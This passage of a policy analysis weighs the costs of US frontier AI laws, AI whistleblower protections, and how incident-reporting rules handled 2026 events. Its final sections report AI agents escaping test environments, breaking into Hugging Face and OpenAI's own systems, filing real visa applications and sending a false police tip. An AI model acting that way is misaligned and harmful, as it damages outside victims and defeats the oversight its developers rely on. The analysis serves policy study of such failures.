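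Fewer app launches mean fewer hits, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third. The estimate excludes the value of better privacy. Much of the evidence comes from comparing Google Play before and after the law, so other changes at Google could explain some of the decline in apps.

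*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. The study covered more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, these websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, with much of the gain going to Google and Facebook. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

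Studies of regulation in general find that the smallest firms don't always bear the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses data on the jobs people do to estimate that firms spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bill on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. A likely reason is that exemptions protect many small firms, while large ones spread fixed costs over more workers. The table above shows the same pattern, with the heaviest burden just past the exemption.

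The frontier AI laws are likely to have smaller effects than the privacy studies found. The GDPR applies to businesses of every size, with only minor relief for small ones, whereas the American laws put their main duties on a handful of companies. The GDPR also restricts how businesses use personal data, which some free apps depended on for income. Publishing a safety framework does not cut off a comparable source of income for AI developers. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover, so using a small supplier could expose a customer to serious legal risk. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers.

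The comparison is closer under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover and has no general revenue exemption for developers of the largest models. It would also be closer in the United States if legislators extended the duties to every business that uses AI.

### Costs for companies that the laws exempt

The findings on websites and their suppliers suggest that exempting a firm from a law doesn't remove all of its compliance costs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law doesn't cover firms that only use or build on other companies' models. But a bank that buys software from such a firm may still ask for its safety policies, test results and a promise to report incidents. If 30 customers each sent a yearly questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, at $100 an hour, the firm would spend $60,000 a year on answering them.

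Disclosure can also reduce this burden. When a large developer publishes its test results, hundreds of smaller firms that build on its model can refer customers to those results instead of running their own tests. Nobody has measured whether disclosure adds more to the burden than it removes. The balance probably depends on whether the reports are detailed enough for lawyers at customers such as banks to accept.

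Companies that modify existing models have worried about whether they would count as frontier developers. The first version of the RAISE Act covered some "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate a large one, and so would have brought in companies with much smaller budgets. The final version leaves distilled models out, as MultiState reports. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's very large model should also fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. New York, like California, counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that used for the original training. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model, and the startup would have done only the last small part of the training.

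Legal questions cost a company money even when the answer is reassuring, because it has to pay a lawyer to find out. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complaining that some key definitions in the original bill were "overly broad/unclear". The final law fixed several of these problems, but the Department of Financial Services can still add reporting requirements by regulation, so companies don't yet know the full cost.

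The state laws let developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as long as they file the same documents as other developers. They must report an incident only once they learn of it, so reporting should cost them little. A requirement to be able to shut a model down would be far more serious. Spangler reports that Governor Hochul has raised the possibility of such a "kill switch" in New York, and that a federal bill would require one. No developer could shut down a model that thousands of people had already copied, so the rule might effectively ban releasing the weights of any model it covered.

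### Several states at once

Companies and the Trump administration also object to the number of laws. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how much they overlap. For example, if a developer spent $2 million on work that satisfies every state and $100,000 on each additional state's own forms and deadlines, complying in three states would cost $2.2 million and complying in all fifty would cost $6.9 million. If each state instead required its own $2 million of separate work, the totals would be $6 million and $100 million.

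The three existing frontier laws are much closer to the first case. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The laws still set different incident-reporting deadlines, but a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. Registration in New York and audits in Illinois are additional requirements.

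New York also allows its office to accept federal incident rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. A developer using this option would still have to send the state a copy of each report but would not have to prepare a second one. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then read the reports without creating reporting duties of their own. This would reduce developers' costs only if those states agreed not to ask for separate reports.

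For most startups, the patchwork of state AI laws consists of laws other than those on frontier models. MultiState counted more than 100 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, on subjects such as companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertisements and landlords' pricing tools. Removing the frontier laws would not simplify these rules for a company that makes chatbots.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge the state laws in court. Until a judge decides, developers have to comply with rules that may not last, and the money they spend on New York's particular requirements would be wasted if the state lost. MultiState thinks New York's act may be easier to defend now that it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, because this weakens the argument that New York is regulating business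 elsewhere.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents think large AI companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Regulatory capture is the broader term for industries bending regulation to their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

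Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. This is a strong answer to the accusation about startups. By the table's figures, the law costs Anthropic $2 million a year and an exempt competitor $50,000, a slight disadvantage for Anthropic. A competitor with $600 million in revenue would pay 0.33 percent of it, compared with 0.02 percent for a company with $10 billion. That disadvantage is real but tiny compared with the cost of computing power, which is a far larger barrier to new companies.

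The industry's lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. The Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, all opposed SB 53. OpenAI also lobbied against it, then in August 2026 asked California to strengthen it.

That request revived the accusation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who doubted that OpenAI's competitors could absorb the cost of stronger safeguards as easily as OpenAI could. Some of these costs, such as designing a monitoring system, are fixed and favor the largest companies. Others, such as the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring, grow with the size of the training run, so a competitor using the same method on a run half as large would need half as much extra computing. A rule requiring such monitoring would therefore be expensive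 for everyone but only a partial barrier to small companies, provided that it kept the revenue exemption.

Large companies could also benefit from a law because it is weak. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI says the rules should not create unnecessary barriers for startups or lock in today's industry structure. It also asks Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks. A single national law would spare every developer the cost of following several, but the largest companies would have the most influence over what it required, and states could no longer pass stricter rules on those risks. Exempting small firms would not prevent this kind of capture, because the large companies would gain at the public's expense rather than their competitors'.

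## AI employees who raised concerns, and what the law covers

Whistleblower protection should cost companies less than any other light rule, since a company that never punishes people for speaking up has almost nothing to pay. Bullock and Arnold (2025) called such protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions" in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report. But the value of these protections depends on whether AI employees have reason to fear speaking up and whether the law would help those who do.

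### Disputes at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing an exit agreement and losing shares they had already earned. The agreement would have barred them from ever criticizing the company, even if they relied only on public facts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate committee that it also forbade them to tell anyone they had signed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop them from future contracts.

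That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so they didn't cover the employees' warnings about risks that were not yet illegal.

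In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She denies this. In October, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported on three more dismissed employees. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

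Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, because that depends on managers' motives and on records that OpenAI holds. A few disputes, mostly at one company, also don't show how common retaliation is, and they leave out people who kept quiet. The exit agreements are the firmest evidence, since OpenAI admitted that the terms existed and apologized for them.

### When a danger breaks no law

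Suppose tests at a California company show that a new model gives excellent help with making a biological weapon once users get around its safeguards. The company releases it anyway, and a tester wants to tell the government. The Institute for Law & AI uses this example to show a gap in the law before SB 53.

Congress has protected whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railroads and food processing, but no federal statute covers private-sector employees as a whole. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, in which case the company could fire the tester. Courts sometimes rule for the employee when a dismissal violates a clear public policy, but an employee can't easily predict whether they will.

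The tester has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the tester has to decide whether to speak before any court rules. The tester could also be liable under trade secret law. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester doesn't suspect a violation, so the immunity probably wouldn't apply.

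Some governments have already closed the first of these gaps. New York and Illinois protect employees in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and federal government employees have had similar protection for decades. The tester would therefore have been better protected in New York, although the state's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section.

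General whistleblower laws, such as those in New York and Illinois, are the strongest candidates for no-regret measures because they protect people who report unsafe food or buildings even if AI turns out to be harmless. But most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so those two states' laws protect few of their employees.

### What SB 53 protects

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between September 2 and September 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, legislators rewrote dozens of lines. When the San Francisco Public Press asked why, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders might cause by revealing proprietary information. The California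 Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes meant to answer opponents.

One of the final law's two protections for employees covers anyone on staff who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 already covers reports of illegal conduct and SB 53 made more conduct illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this the law's major success. An employee can now tell the government that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident, made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large developer, broken its own safety framework.

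Fines already give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. This protection adds another, because a weaker framework leaves employees with fewer violations to report. Bullock and Arnold saw the same problem in a similar proposal.

The second protection covers reports of a danger that breaks no law. It applies only to "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Depending on how broadly the term is read, it might include everyone in information security or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. Companies often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), but contractors have no protection unless a court treats them as employees. Employees of outside evaluators have no protection either.

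The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only weapons the definition lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, so it would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives, however many people might die.

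A covered employee may report activities that "pose" a danger, which includes harm that hasn't happened yet. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but it seems to have confused what employees may report with the definition of "critical safety incident", which mainly determines what companies must report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require an injury or death. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the problem, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, but few people can say whether a new kind of risk threatens 30 lives or 60.

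The law doesn't protect covered employees who go to the press, and the officials they can report to might not act. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and no federal agency has an established authority over the risks employees might report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the law puts the burden of warning about imminent harm on individuals who may lose their livelihoods, when it could have required companies to report the danger themselves.

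The anonymous internal channel may do more good, because large developers must tell their boards about the reports every quarter, which makes it hard for a manager to suppress a complaint. But the law doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify the person who complained, which may not be hard if only a small team can use the channel.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Existing labor law also lets the state impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

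SB 53 also has no provision on equity, which OpenAI used as a threat in 2024. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite self-reported data in which the median pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer reports a danger, loses the job, spends a year out of work and has an even chance of winning a lawsuit. If the court awards only the lost salary, the engineer recovers about $140,000 on average and is more than $400,000 worse off. If it awards double back pay and counts equity, the average award is $557,000, which equals the lost pay but doesn't cover legal fees or any lasting damage to the engineer's career. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity even now, but they want this written into the law.

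Doubling the award costs nothing to a company that doesn't retaliate, unless a court wrongly rules against it. Legislators could therefore have strengthened the remedies in SB 53 without adding much to the cost of compliance.

### The federal bill and the best-practice guide

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that the danger could cause. Whistleblowers could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department didn't act. Companies could not use contracts to make employees give up these rights.

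The bill has support in both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor in the House, called protecting people who report AI security flaws "a matter of national security" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee that must consider the bill.

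congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced, and it had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the bill's best chance of a vote. The House has also been slow on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

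| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Ganz and Koch's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; only safety-related staff for lawful dangers | AI employees; the 2026 amendment adds contractors | Also contractors, outside evaluators, former staff, applicants and board members |
| Lawful dangers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in listed categories | Any "substantial and specific" danger | Any danger to public health, safety or national security |
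| Who may receive the report | Attorney General, federal authority, manager or covered colleague | Government or people inside the company | The same, plus Congress and other agencies |
| Main remedies | Damages and court orders; fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement and double back pay | Double back pay including equity; fines based on revenue; criminal penalties for managers who retaliate |

The guide also tries to close loopholes particular to AI companies. Safety researchers report problems as part of their jobs, so an employer could argue that a report was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to cover such reports. Many AI employees also depend on their employer for a visa, so losing the job could mean having to leave the country. Ganz and Koch want the law to give these employees temporary permission to stay. Only Congress could grant that permission, which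 is one advantage of a federal law.

The guide also recommends presuming that any punishment within 90 days of an employee's report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption would have helped the executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, if her concerns were of a kind the law protected. But an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report to gain 90 days of protection, so the presumption would probably lead to some undeserved claims. Koch runs a nonprofit that helps AI whistleblowers, and the guide lists few such drawbacks.

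A broader approach would leave AI out of the definition. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill in October to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. It would protect employees who exposed false advertising or false safety claims, so its benefits wouldn't depend on AI being dangerous. It is less clear whether "wrongdoing" would include a lawful but dangerous decision.

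### Leaks, bad faith and lawsuits

The most serious drawback is that protected reports could reveal secrets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. An employee who publicly described a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. The Institute proposes limiting protection, if necessary, to reports made to a secure government office. Ganz and Koch also advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States, but their reason is that no American law has done so.

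A secure office might also prevent disputes like the one over the three dismissed employees. If employees had a designated place to take confidential material, a company would have less reason to treat a genuine warning as a leak. Bullock and Arnold recommend a hotline for this purpose. They argue that uncertainty about future risks gives it option value, because officials could act quickly on an unexpected warning. The office would need staff who understand frontier models, so the cost would move from companies to taxpayers, and the office would become a target for spies.

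Gandhi worried that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high". There is little evidence on whether this would happen in AI. The reasonable-belief requirement already excludes people who invent a danger, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers the rewards that bring the SEC so many useless tips. A disgruntled employee could still file a weak claim, and the company would have to pay lawyers to answer it.

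Narrow wording doesn't necessarily reduce legal costs. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53's caveats will make lawsuits long and expensive. A court may have to decide whether the employee was "covered" and whether the danger was catastrophic before it can consider whether the company retaliated. Suppose a simple law leads to three lawsuits a year that cost $1 million each, and a narrow one leads to two that cost $1.5 million each because of these extra questions. Legal costs are $3 million a year under both laws, but the narrow one protects fewer people.

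### Whether the narrow version protects anyone

SB 53 would have done little in the known disputes. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI in public, which the law doesn't protect. It doesn't protect an open letter either, although a current safety employee with the same fears could now take them to the Attorney General. The executive's concerns about children had nothing to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so they would qualify only if she was reporting a violation of law. The three employees' protection would depend on what they reported and to whom.

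The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test because frontier AI laws are supposed to prevent events like it. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, which was unlikely for a break-in at one company. Grassley's bill would probably have protected the warning, since an AI model attacking another company's systems is a specific danger and arguably a substantial one.

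SB 53 does protect some people. The tester in the biological weapon example could now report the danger without breaking the law's terms, and anyone at a large developer who knew that its published safety claims were false could report that. The protection for exposing false claims is closer to a no-regret measure, because its value doesn't depend on a catastrophe. It also doesn't depend on the narrow definition of a covered employee that legislators added in September 2025.

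Public pressure worked faster than any of these laws could have. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after journalists reported them, but SB 53, Grassley's bill and the guide would not protect an employee who went to a journalist. Employees would gain more from a government office they trusted to act on their reports, which SB 53 does not provide.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an anonymized report each year on the warnings received from covered employees. A low number of warnings would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the companies were behaving well, that few employees were covered, or that those who were covered were still afraid to report.

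## What the first frontier AI laws caught and missed

In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. The law's supporters had worried about this sort of event. No deaths or injuries were reported. The incident is a fair test of low-regret rules because their supporters expect them to produce useful information before a catastrophe.

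### Escapes from testing

The most detailed public account comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. Its claims are accusations, and the case is at an early stage. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the complaint, gives figures of roughly 700 agents and 17,600 separate actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks.

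Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two other cases, which Anthropic disclosed in October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.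 Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

The public learned about most of this through voluntary disclosure. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), credits independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents broke into. Voluntary disclosure has limits, though. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack quiet, since Hugging Face already knew, but most of the 80 losses of control probably had no outside victim who could have reported them. Bonta says OpenAI has still not given the state a detailed account of them all.

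### The words that kept the incident out

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is mostly because of the law's wording.

A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July incident was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but there is no sign that it hurt anyone. The clause on stolen weights has the same condition, and the clause on catastrophic harm requires far more damage than anyone has reported.

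Only the clause on deception leaves room for argument. It requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. One argument for applying it is that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which the law lists as a route to catastrophe. But escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and it is unclear whether a break-in at one company makes a billion-dollar loss materially more likely.

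New York's and Illinois's laws would also have missed the incident if they had been in force, because they use the same definition. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't help if developers don't have to report the event.

The reporting deadlines also run from the date a company discovers an incident. Even if California had required a report of the false police tip, Anthropic could have waited until October to file it and still met the 15-day limit. SB 53 lets each company decide how closely to monitor its models, so a company that monitors less has fewer incidents to report.

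### What the EU's rules added

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is killed or injured. Signatories must also analyze the root causes and send a final report. On paper, the European rules did much better than California's.

The EU still relies on companies to explain their own failures. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The inquiries that followed the recent incidents were voluntary and limited. GovAI thinks they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

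The timing also weakened the EU's position, because the attack came shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The EU publishes little of what it receives, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials learned more from the notification than they could have from OpenAI's blog posts.

### The Midas Project's accusation

SB 53's transparency duty was tested in September, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) sets out the argument in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign each model a risk tier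 from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require certain precautions.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing risk tiers for any of them. Its system cards used a different document, its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July attack had made famous.

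OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This defense would make the legally required document little more than a guide to commitments the company makes elsewhere. It also doesn't explain the missing tiers, since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes.

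This is roughly how a disclosure rule should work. A small nonprofit compared a published promise with three published system cards, and the check cost taxpayers nothing. No one needed to prove that a model was dangerous. The rule's weakness is enforcement, because only the Attorney General can seek a fine. Even if the state proved all three violations and got the maximum penalty, OpenAI would pay $3 million. When Bonta sued the company two months later, the complaint's title page cited other laws.

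It is less clear that the missing tiers would have made anyone safer, because they would have covered released models, and the agents that entered Hugging Face ran on experimental ones. But a loss-of-control tier for the June preview would have forced OpenAI to say publicly, a month before the attack, how serious it thought the risk of losing control was with its newest models.

### A lawsuit under older laws

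Bonta's office relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Both apply to businesses of every kind. Much of the case is about honesty. Bonta says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, then broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire reports that one of the promises at issue is the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework.

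If the claim succeeds, it will support the no-regret argument for publishing safety frameworks, because a state can hold a company to a published promise under ordinary consumer law without proving any risk of catastrophe. It would give weaker support to SB 53 itself, because OpenAI first published a Preparedness Framework voluntarily, long before California required one.

The older laws have smaller penalties per violation. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could instead treat every misled customer as a separate violation. Bonta is also seeking an injunction, which would probably matter more than the money if it changed how OpenAI tests its models.

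The investigation got information out of OpenAI that SB 53's reporting duty had not, including that there were more than 80 incidents. But it was slow. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued in mid-November, four months after the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the office accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found.

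The suit also gives other developers a reason to disclose less. OpenAI gave the state a count of its own failures, and that count is now one of the most quoted lines in the case against it. Hoefer had warned two weeks earlier that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A rule barring the state from using such reports as evidence, like the one in the federal law on cyber incidents, would make it safer for developers to be candid. But it would also have kept Bonta from using the count if OpenAI had supplied it in a protected report.

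### Attempts to redraw the definition

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower SB 53 was a mistake. SB 1047 defined a safety incident more loosely, as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. That definition might well have covered the July attack, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk.

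Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, including OpenAI. OpenAI was nevertheless the first major lab to ask for a stronger version.

OpenAI made its request on August 21, about a month after disclosing the attack. It wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger security throughout a model's development. Constantin reports that OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

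The monitoring requirement is the most valuable part of this proposal because it would deal with companies that don't look for problems. The proposal's definition is narrow in a different way from California's. It doesn't require an injury, and the word "could" would let it cover failed attempts, but it excludes anything that affects only the developer.

The federal government chose broader wording. In October, shortly after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance: CISA, which handles cybersecurity, the standards body NIST and the National Security Agency. According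 to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and fix the failure before restarting the system.

The table applies each definition to four of the 2026 cases. The results are interpretations of the wording, not official decisions, except for California's view of the Hugging Face case.

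| Case | State laws | EU Code | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to California | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Unlikely | Probably | No, because it affected no third party | Yes |
| Visa applications on a live website | No | Unlikely | Probably not | Probably |
| False tip to the police | No | Unlikely | Probably not | Probably |

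The only definition that probably covers all four cases comes from voluntary guidance. The task force demands disclosure, but Congress has passed no law requiring it.

GovAI would put similar ideas into binding rules. Its brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change would have covered cases that California's law left out. GovAI also wants independent investigators to examine sufficiently serious events, developers to plan how to fix what went wrong, and officials to check that they carry out those plans. Rules on which data a company must preserve would help the investigators. Better ways to trace an agent to its operator would help victims, since Hugging Face could warn OpenAI only once it knew whose agents were attacking it. GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbors that reward early, candid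 reports.

These repairs would cost more than the present law, but probably not much more. Suppose a short report takes 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $6,000. If OpenAI filed 80 a year, it would spend $480,000, and five developers filing that many each would spend $2.4 million in total. Handling those 400 reports would cost the government about $2.3 million, at the $5,700 per report implied by CISA's estimates for its own cyber rule. Independent investigations would add perhaps $2 million for each serious case. The total would still be small compared with the cost of delaying a model by even a few weeks.

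A broader definition would also make the law easier to evaluate. With ten incidents a year, it would take nearly a century to collect enough cases to detect a 13 percent improvement. With 400 a year, it would take a little over two years of data from before the law changed and about as much from afterward. The comparison would be rough, because better monitoring would find more incidents even while fewer were occurring.

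### Congress and the states

While California considered a stronger law, some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating the development of AI models at all. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Transformer called the best and most serious AI safety bill yet. Its transparency rules resemble those of California and New York, but its audits go further than Illinois's. Federally licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own framework. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do what the auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

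In return, the draft would preempt (block) state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people deploy AI. This distinction matters after July because the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. The amendment that OpenAI requested from California would govern models in training and evaluation, so the draft would probably block it as a law on development. On the other hand, a competent auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring a model able to carry out such an attack, while a state with a stronger reporting law would learn of the failure only afterward.

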